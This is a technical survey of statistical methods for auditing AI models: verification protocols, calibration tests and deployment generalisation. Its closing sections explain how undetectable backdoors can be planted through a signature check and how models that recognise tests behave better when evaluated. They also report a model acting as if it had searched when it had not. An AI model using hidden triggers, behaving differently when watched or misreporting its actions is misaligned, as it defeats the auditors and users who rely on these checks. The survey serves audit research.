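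The auditor needs about 1,080 rounds to tell these two cases apart with a 5% chance of error each way. To treat models within 0.05 of each other as the same, it needs about 4,300. Neither number depends on k, so the protocol works for whole answers, for which closeness testing is far from practical. An honest developer can also do its part, because it only has to compute each response's probability under the two models and name the model that gives the higher probability.

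| The developer's claim | Auditor alone | With the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| At most half of the outcomes can occur | k/log k | Constant |
| The distribution is uniform | √k | √k |
| The entropy has a stated value | k/log k | Roughly √k |
| The distribution is far from uniform, rather than close to it | k/log k | Constant |

*(Order of growth in the number of samples, for fixed distances and error probabilities.)*

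Without a developer, proving farness is no easier than proving closeness, because the auditor can use the same test and swap the verdicts. With a developer, the two claims are no longer symmetrical, because the developer can prove farness by telling the models' responses apart, which would be impossible if the models were the same. To prove closeness in the same way, the developer would have to show that it can't tell the responses apart, which it could fake by failing on purpose.

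The protocol can also keep the developer's data confidential. If the two distributions hardly overlap, an honest developer almost always correctly names which one a sample came from. The auditor already knows the answer, so the reply reveals almost nothing new. For smaller distances, Canonne and colleagues have the auditor first combine several samples to push large distances toward 1 and small ones toward 0. This works if the smaller distance is less than the square of the larger one.

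They also consider two companies that each know only their own distribution. In the simplest version, the auditor sends the response to the first company, which reports the probability it assigns to that response, and the second company compares this with its own probability. This reveals something about the first company's data to a competitor, so they give another version that prevents it.

A company might use such a proof to answer an accusation that it is reselling a competitor's model. But a company can easily create a large total variation distance between a copy and the original. If the copy adds a space at the start of every response and the original never starts with one, the distance is 1. To rule out such tricks, the auditor could reduce each response to a feature that matters, such as the type of advice it gives, and send only that. The proof would then show that the models differ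 in that feature.

### Checking the developer's grading

For most audits, a more useful application is to have the developer do most of the grading. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can verify a claimed rate, such as a harm rate or accuracy, while grading only a small share of the responses.

Suppose a developer claims that experts would judge 80% of its model's medical answers correct, and the auditor wants to reject the claim if the true figure is more than four percentage points away. In the simplest version of the protocol, the auditor collects 18,445 fresh questions and sends them to the developer, who returns a grade for the model's answer to each. The auditor rejects the claim if the average grade is more than two points from 80%. Otherwise, the auditor regrades 299 randomly chosen answers and rejects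 the claim if any grade differs from the developer's.

With 95% probability, the model's accuracy on these questions is within one point of its overall accuracy. In that case, if the claim is more than four points off, the accuracy on the sample differs from the claim by more than three points. To report an average within two points of the claimed 80%, the developer then has to falsify more than 1% of the grades. Checking 299 grades finds at least one falsified grade with 95% probability. The total chance of a wrong verdict is at most 10%.

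An auditor working alone with the same error rate would need only about 910 questions but would have to grade all of them. The saving in grading grows as the tolerance shrinks. With a tolerance of one point instead of four, the auditor regrades 1,197 answers, compared with about 13,900 when working alone, but has to collect about 295,000 questions. In general, if g is the gap between the errors the auditor must accept and those the auditor must reject, the number of gradings falls from order 1/g² to order 1/g. The number of questions stays at order 1/g², and Couteau and colleagues prove that no conversation with the developer can reduce it unless the rate is close to 0 or 1.

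For a rare harm, the developer's help barely reduces the number of gradings the auditor needs, because the zero-failure test already takes only on the order of 1/p gradings to certify that the harm's rate is at most p.

Honest disagreement between graders is a more serious obstacle. If the developer's graders and the auditor's disagree on a fraction ρ of answers, a protocol can work only if the gap is larger than 2ρ. For a gap of four points, the graders must disagree on less than 2% of answers. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works above that level, however many samples the auditor draws.

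If a computer program generates the questions, many auditors can use the same answers graded by the developer. The parties first fix the model and the grading rules, then choose the questions using a public random number drawn afterward, such as a lottery result. The developer grades the answers once, and each auditor checks a different random selection. The auditors must keep their selections secret until the developer has committed to its grades. The result applies only to the generated questions, and if these are at total variation distance τ from real questions, the rate on real questions could differ by up to τ.

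### Protecting the auditor's samples

Real questions may come from users' private conversations, which the auditor may not want to show to a developer it doesn't trust. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) studies proofs in which neither the auditor's messages nor the verdict reveal much about any one sample. The proofs use differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one sample can change the probability of any particular exchange.

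Strict privacy removes the advantage of secret coin tosses, at least when each side sends one message. With 10,000 samples, this happens if changing one sample changes the probabilities of the auditor's possible messages by only about 1%, ignoring constants. The auditor's message then depends so little on the particular samples that the developer, who knows the distribution, could produce a typical message without seeing them. With a much looser privacy limit, secret coin tosses help again. A November 2026 revision withdrew the paper's earlier claims about a related kind of proof after the researchers found an error.

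### Samples the developer can't see or change

All of these proofs require genuine samples from the model in question. An auditor who uses the developer's own interface can't be sure of getting them, because a developer that recognizes the auditor's prompts can defeat these proofs too, for example by returning only responses that are on its list.

The farness protocol has a further weakness if the samples come from the developer's servers. The developer can tell whether each response the auditor sends back came from its own model or the reference by checking whether the response is in its logs. A company reselling an exact copy of the reference could then name the right source almost every time and wrongly convince the auditor that the models differ.

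The auditor could avoid both problems by running the model on hardware that the developer can't observe, provided it is the model the public uses. Canonne and colleagues suggest that another arrangement becomes realistic when a proof needs only a few samples. The prover commits to its data in advance, and the verifier receives a few trusted samples from that data.

These protocols have been proved to work in theory, but no auditor appears to have used one on a deployed model yet. Couteau and colleagues say that they are not proposing a complete auditing system. Their guarantees assume that the model is fixed before the audit. They say one of the most important open problems is how to handle a developer who changes the model after seeing the questions.

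## How many answers does it take to test calibration?

An auditor can check a model's stated confidence by asking it questions with known answers. Each question gives a pair (v, y) of stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and a perfectly calibrated model gets a fraction v of the answers with confidence v right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average over all answers of

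|accuracy at confidence v − v|.

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and gets 80% of those right, and assigns 60% confidence to the other half and gets 60% of those right. The gaps are 10 points and 0 points, so the ECE is 5 points. If few answers share the same confidence, evaluators sort them into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

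### Two faults of the usual measure

The ECE can jump when the stated confidences barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two equally common questions, one the model always gets wrong and one it always gets right. If the model states 50% for both, it is perfectly calibrated. If it states 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second, each confidence belongs to a single question, and the ECE jumps from 0 to 49.9 points. Binning doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal bins has a boundary at 50%, which separates the questions and gives an error of about 50 points, while an odd number puts both in the same bin and gives 0.

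The second fault is that a binned estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 50%, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5, so the observed accuracy differs from 50% by about 4 percentage points on average. The ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so errors in different bins don't cancel out.

For n answers in B bins, this false error scales as √(B/n). If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, ten bins give an average ECE of about 7 points with 200 answers and 3 points with 1,000. Reducing that average to 1 point takes about 9,800 answers. Before treating an ECE as evidence of miscalibration, an auditor can simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same stated confidences to see how large an ECE chance alone produces.

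### How far the confidences would have to move

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the distance from calibration, the smallest average change in the stated confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the two-question example, moving both confidences to 50% is enough, so the distance is only 0.1 points.

This distance can depend on facts that the pairs (v, y) don't reveal. Suppose a model answers 120 questions, stating 40% for 60 of them and 60% for the other 60, and gets half of each group right. There are two ways to make it calibrated:

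- Move all 120 confidences to 50%. The average change is 10 points.
- Move ten of the right answers from 40% to 50%, and ten of the wrong answers from 60% to 50%. The model is then right on 20 of 50 answers at 40%, 10 of 20 at 50%, and 30 of 50 at 60%. The average change is only 1.7 points.

The second way works if the model always gets the same questions right, because a better forecaster could then pick out those 20 questions. If every answer is a fresh coin toss, no such questions exist, and all the confidences have to change. The pairs look the same in both cases. Błasiok and colleagues call the smallest distance consistent with the pairs the lower distance (1.7 points here) and the largest the upper distance (10 points).

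The smooth calibration error tracks the lower distance. To compute it, the auditor gives each confidence level a weight w(v) between −1 and 1 and averages

w(v) × (y − v)

over all the answers, choosing the weights that make the average as large as possible. The weights of two confidence levels can't differ by more than the levels themselves do. In the example, accuracy is 10 points above the stated confidence at 40% and 10 points below it at 60%. The two weights can differ by at most 0.2, so the best choice is 0.1 and −0.1, and the smooth calibration error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 point. Without the restriction, the weights would be 1 and −1, and the result would be the ECE of 10 points. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth calibration error is always between half and twice the lower distance.

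They also suggest that evaluators who prefer bins correct the binned ECE by adding the bin width. Apart from sampling error, the sum is at least as large as the upper distance. With ten equal bins, though, even a binned ECE of zero shows only that the model is within 10 points of calibration. Narrower bins add less to the sum but make the binned ECE noisier. With 1,000 answers spread evenly over all confidence levels, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average sum of about 9 points even with the best number of bins.

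### The calibration test

Hu and colleagues define a calibration tester using the lower distance. Given n independent pairs, it must accept a perfectly calibrated model and reject one whose lower distance is at least ε, each with probability at least 2/3. This requires on the order of 1/ε² answers. Repeating the test lowers the chance of error, as with other testers.

The proof that fewer are not enough uses a model that states the same confidence every time. If it always states 55%, it is perfectly calibrated when 55% of its answers are correct and 5 points away from calibration when 50% are. Telling these two cases apart with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 1,080 answers. For a distance of 1 point, the same calculation gives about 27,000.

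The test has three steps:

1. Sort the n answers by stated confidence.
2. Compute the smooth calibration error of the sample. It is enough to enforce the restriction on weights between neighboring answers in the sorted list.
3. Reject if the result is above ε/4, and accept otherwise.

With enough samples, the computed error is within ε/4 of the true error. A calibrated model has a true error of 0, so its computed error is at most ε/4. A model at distance ε has a true error of at least ε/2, so its computed error is at least ε/4. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many confidence levels the model uses, because nearby levels must have similar weights, which makes random misses above and below the stated confidence largely cancel. Hu and colleagues don't give the constant factor, so 1,080 is a minimum for ε = 0.05, not a recommended sample size.

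The paper's algorithm for the second step treats the problem as finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network, and solves it by processing the answers one at a time. It took about 2 seconds for 32,768 answers, while a general-purpose solver took 245 seconds.

Measures closer to the binned ECE need more data. Hu and colleagues prove that two of them require at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 answers. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 answers instead of 10,000 when ε is 0.01. As in Paninski's construction, they randomly raise or lower the accuracy at each of many confidence levels. They also ran a simulation in which accuracy was always 1 point above the stated confidence. With 1,025 answers, the smooth test usually accepted the model at ε = 0.01, the smallest distance they tried. A test based on a blurred version of the ECE usually rejected it at any ε below 0.05.

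Tolerance adds far less to the number of samples needed in calibration testing than in uniformity testing. To accept models within ε₁ of calibration and reject those beyond ε₂, the auditor needs on the order of 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)² answers. The smooth calibration error is precise enough for this only if ε₂ is more than four times ε₁. Otherwise, the auditor must compute the lower distance directly, which takes longer but uses the same data.

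### When more samples don't settle the question

An auditor who records the questions as well as the pairs can try to compute the exact distance from calibration. Qiao (2026) proves in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that this is NP-hard even when the distribution is fully known, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Estimating the distance to within ε takes at least on the order of √N/ε random samples, where N is the number of possible questions. With a million questions and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 samples.

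The reason is the same as in the example with 120 questions. The auditor has to see a question at least twice to learn whether the model always gets it right or was only lucky, and random samples rarely repeat. An auditor of a language model can choose to ask a question again, but Qiao's bound doesn't cover that case.

A one-sided guarantee takes fewer samples. On the order of 1/ε³ are enough to ensure that the distance computed from the sample exceeds the true distance by at most ε, so a large computed distance is good evidence of miscalibration. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the computed distance can fall below the true one, which makes a small value weak evidence of calibration.

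The ECE is even harder to estimate. If confidences can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite number of samples is enough in general. Language models usually state whole percentages, which makes estimation possible, but it still takes many samples. If a model used all 101 values equally often, an auditor who didn't bin them would need about 100,000 answers to reduce the false error to 1 percentage point.

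### What miscalibration costs the people who rely on it

Suppose a user checks any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. If the model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, the user skips checks worth making and would do better to read "90%" as "70%". The calibration decision loss is the largest reduction in average loss that any decision maker, with losses in a fixed range, could get by remapping the model's confidences in this way. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

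*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether this loss can be tested depends on which remappings the auditor considers. If any remapping is allowed, no finite number of samples is enough, just as with the ECE. If remappings must preserve the order of the confidences, roughly 1/ε² samples are enough.

Requiring remappings to be smooth isn't enough. A smooth remapping can waver slightly above and below 50%, and a user who acts only above 50% changes their decision at each crossing. The remapping can therefore pick out any pattern of confidence levels, including patterns that exist only in the sample.

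A model can also pass the smooth test and still mislead such a user every time. Suppose it states 50.1% confidence for the question it always gets wrong and 49.9% for the one it always gets right. The smooth calibration error is only 0.05 points, but a user who trusts answers above 50% makes the wrong choice on both questions. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a remedy from earlier work, in which the user adds random noise to each confidence before acting on it. Noise of up to 2.2 points in either direction would reduce this user's errors from 100% to about 52%.

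### A measure that honest forecasts minimize

Training or selecting models for low ECE may also encourage them to misstate their confidence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers questions whose true chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states each true chance almost never repeats a value, so the observed accuracy at each value is 0 or 1, and the unbinned ECE is at least 33 points. A forecaster who always states 50% has an average ECE of about 4 points on 100 questions. Even a miscalibrated forecaster who always states 51% has a far lower ECE than the one who states the true chances.

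Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It splits the answers into two bins at a random cutoff, adds up v − y within each bin, squares the two totals, adds them, and divides by n². The final value is the average over all cutoffs. If p is the true chance of a right answer, the expected square of a bin's total is

(Σ (v − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

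The second term, added over both bins, is the same whatever the forecaster states. The first term is zero for honest forecasts, so no misstatement can lower the expected error. In the example with 100 questions, the honest forecaster's average error is 0.00241, and that of the forecaster who always states 50% is 0.00250. The difference is small because a forecaster who always states the average accuracy is also calibrated. A calibration test based on this measure has the same 1/ε² rate as the smooth test, and its running time grows only in proportion to n.

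| Quantity | Order of growth in the number of answers |
|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error, lower distance | 1/ε² |
| Averaged two-bin error | 1/ε² |
| Decision loss, order-preserving remappings | Roughly 1/ε² |
| Blurred ECE and a related interval measure | At least about 1/ε^2.5 |
| Exact distance, with N possible questions | At least √N/ε |
| ECE, or decision loss with any remapping, for continuous confidences | No finite number is enough |

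### What measurements of language models support

Published tests of stated confidence use far fewer answers than a fine-grained test needs, but they can detect severe overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of models from six companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. A gap that large can be detected with few answers. If a model's answers were right 98% of the time, the chance of five or more errors in 30 answers would be about one in 3,300.

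In the same audit, 120 of the 167 wrong answers across all six companies' models had a stated confidence above 80%. This figure is weak evidence about calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would give all its wrong answers with confidence above 80%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. They scored the models by the Brier score, the average of (v − y)², for which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. With 200 questions, the standard error of such a score can be as large as 0.02, so the results don't show that either model did better than the volunteer. The error bars in the main comparison cover only the variation between the three runs.

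The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy. It equals the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus the average of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy at each confidence level. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. That alone doesn't prove they are miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 50% would score 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The excess of 0.117 implies a root-mean-square gap of at least 34 points between its confidence and its accuracy, or at least about 25 points after allowing for sampling error.

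Results are much less certain for questions that models could only answer by guessing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the best models were underconfident on these questions, giving 25% confidence but being right more often. There were only 50 such questions, and a model guessing at random would get between about 13% and 37% of them right in 95% of tests.

For difficult tasks, even 100 questions can be hard to collect. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt 87 of them. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, there is a 71.4% chance that the model had stated more confidence in the settled one. This measures how well the model ranks problems. Halving every stated confidence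 would leave the figure unchanged but could make the model poorly calibrated. With 87 attempts, the margin of error for the overall success rate can exceed 10 percentage points in each direction, so only a large average gap between confidence and success would be clear.

*Blind Spots* (2026), a study of how models perform on computer terminal tasks, requests each confidence estimate five times and averages the answers. This measures the calibration of the average, but a user who asks once gets a single, noisier estimate.

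### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated on average but badly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose it states 70% confidence for 500 medical and 500 legal answers, and gets 80% of the medical and 60% of the legal ones right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it would pass every test described so far, even though its legal answers are right 10 percentage points less often than stated. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, as with older patients and patients of a particular clinic.

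Adding groups increases the number of answers surprisingly slowly. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that an auditor can estimate a given model's multicalibration error to within ε from roughly

(d + m)/ε²

answers. Here m is the number of confidence values that the model uses, and d (the VC dimension) measures how varied the groups are. For a list of groups, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, so it is below 20 for a million groups. With ten confidence values and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 12,000 answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

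The computation can be harder than the data collection. One method tries every combination of overconfidence and underconfidence at the m confidence values and searches for the group that best fits each combination. Ten values require 1,024 searches, but 101 values require about 2.5 × 10^30. Okoroafor proves that for some collections of groups, even approximating the multicalibration error is NP-hard. For some of these collections, a developer could efficiently train a multicalibrated model even though an auditor could not efficiently measure the error of a model someone else trained.

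*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that training a multicalibrated predictor takes about 1/ε³ samples when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration or a fixed number of groups. At ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 samples instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The 12,000 answers for a million groups could miss a large gap between confidence and accuracy in a small group, because the usual error measure weights each group by its size. If a group accounts for 1% of the questions, a 10-point gap within it adds only 0.1 points to the measure. Detecting that requires ε = 0.001, for which the formula gives 30 million answers. An auditor who knows which group to check can sample it directly. Among answers with a stated confidence of 60%, it takes about 265 to tell 60% accuracy from 50%, with a 5% chance of error each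 way. If the auditor instead drew questions at random from all groups, they would need about 26,500 to get 265 from this group.

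## Does a result hold for prompts and conditions that were not tested?

A bound on the harm rate applies to the prompt distribution the auditor sampled. If people send different prompts after deployment, the harm rate can change even if the model stays the same.

### Carrying a bound over to other prompts

Suppose the total variation distance between the test prompts and the deployment prompts is η. No event can then be more than η likelier in deployment than in the test. If the model, its settings and the grader stay the same, a harmful response is one such event, so

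harm rate in deployment ≤ harm rate in the test + η.

If the test gives a bound of 0.1% and η is 5%, the bound for deployment is 5.1%. The bound is this high because 5% of the deployment prompts could be of a kind the test left out, such as requests in another language, and the model could respond harmfully to all of them. An auditor who knows which kind is missing can test it separately. If the harm rate is at most 1% on the missing 5% of prompts and at most 0.1% on the rest, the overall rate is at most 0.145%.

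Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, prove a version of this rule for paraphrases. They study models that learn to judge answers from transcripts of debates between other models. Their audit checks whether this training makes a model worse at related questions that nobody monitors. Several generators paraphrase each question, and the auditor looks for any paraphrase on which the model has declined by more than a set threshold. If 299 paraphrases from each generator show no such decline, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of every generator's paraphrases would show none. (The confidence stays at 95% however many generators there are, because the claim can fail only if the bound for the worst generator is wrong.)

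The 99% figure also holds for any mixture of the generators. For users whose wording is within total variation distance r of such a mixture, it falls to 99% − r, or 94% if r is 5%. Wang and colleagues point out that the audit does not estimate r, so the auditor has to justify its value separately.

For rare harms, it is more useful to assume that no prompt is more than W times as common in deployment as in the test. The bound then grows by a factor of at most W, as it does with a cap on the weights in importance sampling. If W is 10, a bound of 0.1% on the test prompts becomes 1% in deployment. To certify 0.1% in deployment, the auditor has to certify 0.01% on the test prompts, which takes 29,956 clean responses instead of 2,995.

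No finite W exists if people send even one prompt that could never have appeared in the test, so an auditor may need both assumptions. If the limit W holds for all but a fraction η of the deployment prompts, the harm rate in deployment is at most W times the test bound, plus η.

### Benchmark prompts and real ones

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, measuring similarity by shared words and by embeddings. On both measures, benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries (0.18 against 0.057 for shared words, and 0.19 against 0.055 for embeddings).

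These figures show that the benchmarks are a poor sample of ordinary use, but they don't provide a value for η or W. Average similarity also depends on how varied each collection is, and real queries may differ greatly from one another. Kaur adds that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, whereas the benchmarks imitate attacks. The benchmarks could therefore resemble real attacks even though they differ from ordinary traffic. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

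A test that finds no harm puts no upper bound on the harm rate in deployment without some assumption that links the distribution of test prompts to the distribution of deployment prompts. The prompts that cause harm could be very rare in the test and still make up nearly all of the deployment traffic.

### The average prompt and every prompt

Random sampling can estimate a harm rate, which is an average over prompts, but it can't establish a claim about every prompt, such as "No prompt makes this model reveal its users' data." Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a phrase that triggers the behavior. An auditor who draws 10,000 random prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and would need about 30 million to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. Importance sampling over the responses to a given prompt doesn't help if that prompt lacks the trigger.

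An audit might correctly certify that this model misbehaves on fewer than one prompt in a million, but someone who knows the trigger can use it every time. For that person's prompts, W is ten million, so the certified bound does not limit how often the model misbehaves on them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an auditor who searches for the trigger instead of drawing prompts at random can still fail to find it. Their example is a bank that pays a contractor to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The contractor wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of its digits.

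The contractor can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The contractor adds a routine to the classifier to check whether one part of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the routine overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise, the classifier works as usual.

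By the theorem, if one-way functions exist, a contractor can plant such a backdoor whatever the training procedure. No efficient algorithm that only submits inputs and reads the decisions can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because finding one would amount to forging a digital signature. Seeing applications that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new applications that do.

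A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, so the theorem does not rule out finding a valid signature by trying every possible one. But if one random string in 2^128 were valid, an auditor trying a billion strings a second would need about 10^22 years to find one.

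This theorem covers auditors who see only inputs and outputs. Someone who reads the classifier's code or weights might notice the signature check, though they still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. A second theorem shows that the contractor can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a small network whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The contractor follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers.

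Both theorems are about classifiers. The first construction would be easy to apply to a language model behind an interface, because the company could check each prompt for a signature before passing it to the model. The second is much further from current practice, because developers train all the layers of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. Neither theorem implies that ordinary training creates such backdoors or that any developer has planted one.

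An attacker who can only tamper with the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger rule entirely through the labels on training examples. The training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the model's weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. But the defender needs examples of triggers, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor operate has none.

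Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also look for ways to make a backdoor harmless. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because they show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs can work, but only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

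### Models that recognize a test

A model can also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Drawing more samples then only gives the auditor a more precise measure of how the model behaves under test conditions. Suppose a model causes harm in 2% of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test. A million clean test responses would put the 95% upper bound on its harm rate at 0.0003%, nearly 7,000 times below the real rate.

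If a model recognizes a share s of the test prompts as tests and always behaves well on those, and the other test prompts are like real ones, the observed harm rate is (1 − s) times the real rate. When s is 90%, a 1% bound on the observed rate is a 10% bound on the real rate. Certifying a real rate of 1% then takes 2,995 clean responses instead of 299, and no number is enough if the model recognizes every test prompt.

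Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, the chance that a model rated the test as more test-like ranged from 76% to 89%, and newer releases from the same company did better. The scores depend partly on which model wrote the real conversations. All the models compared on this point rated those by Claude models as more realistic, so a different mix of conversations can change the models' ranking.

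Developers often count how many times a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore offers fairly weak reassurance when it reports that a model called Beam mentions being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in deployment, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards.

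Reading a model's internal activations is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that preceded it, using ten linear probes (simple classifiers) and two other kinds of method. None consistently did better than chance.

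It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In some of the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, strengthening or weakening a model's internal signs of recognition changed its behavior on safety tests. In another, adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior have been modest so far. A modest effect can still invalidate a bound on the rate of a rare harm. If recognition lowers the harm rate during tests by 0.1 percentage points, a measured rate of 5% means a real rate of 5.1%, but a measured rate of 0.01% means a real rate of 0.11%, which is 11 times as high.

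Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic found cases where an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 complied even though its activations suggested that it saw the situation as a fake scenario meant to test whether it would refuse.

### Sampling from real conversations

One remedy is to test a new model on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations from the previous model's users, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next response, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The test prompts closely resemble what the new model will receive, which keeps η small and W close to 1 as long as usage doesn't change much.

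Such conversations are much harder to recognize as tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the model's runs on conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of its production conversations. For the simulated conversations, the share was within a factor of 2.6 of the production figure. By definition, the total variation distance between the conventional tests and production is therefore at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.935. Adding that distance to a bound on the harm rate in testing gives a bound for production that is too high to be useful.

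When the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved, rather than changes in the prompts. A confidence interval computed from the simulated responses would not account for this kind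 of error.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can use public conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but too rough to certify that a problem's rate is below a limit.

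Tests based on real traffic still need large samples. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million simulated ones. To look for new kinds of misbehavior after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 production conversations. They calculated that they should find any kind that occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations, or about 20 times in the sample. The calculation assumes that their search detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

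Some dangerous situations also have no real usage to sample. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares tests with records of the UK institute's staff using a coding agent. It notes that many of the risks it studies arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't give to models yet. So even in a realistic setting, a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

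### When a result expires

Harm rates can change substantially from one model version to the next. Williams and colleagues report how many ChatGPT responses per 100,000 contained hateful content for each of four successive OpenAI models.

| Model | Hateful responses per 100,000 | Below a 0.02% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | No |

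A certificate that GPT-5's rate was below 0.02% would have been correct, but users could not have relied on it for GPT-5.1. For a typical category, rates also varied more during one model's deployment than between neighboring models, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions may explain part of this.

Audit results also depend on the product around the model. Claude Fable 5.1 passes some conversations to older models when its safety filters flag them. Anthropic audited the system with this feature on and found slightly worse behavior on several measures, because some of those older models are less well behaved. An audit of the main model alone would not have measured this, and the result would change if Anthropic chose different replacement models.

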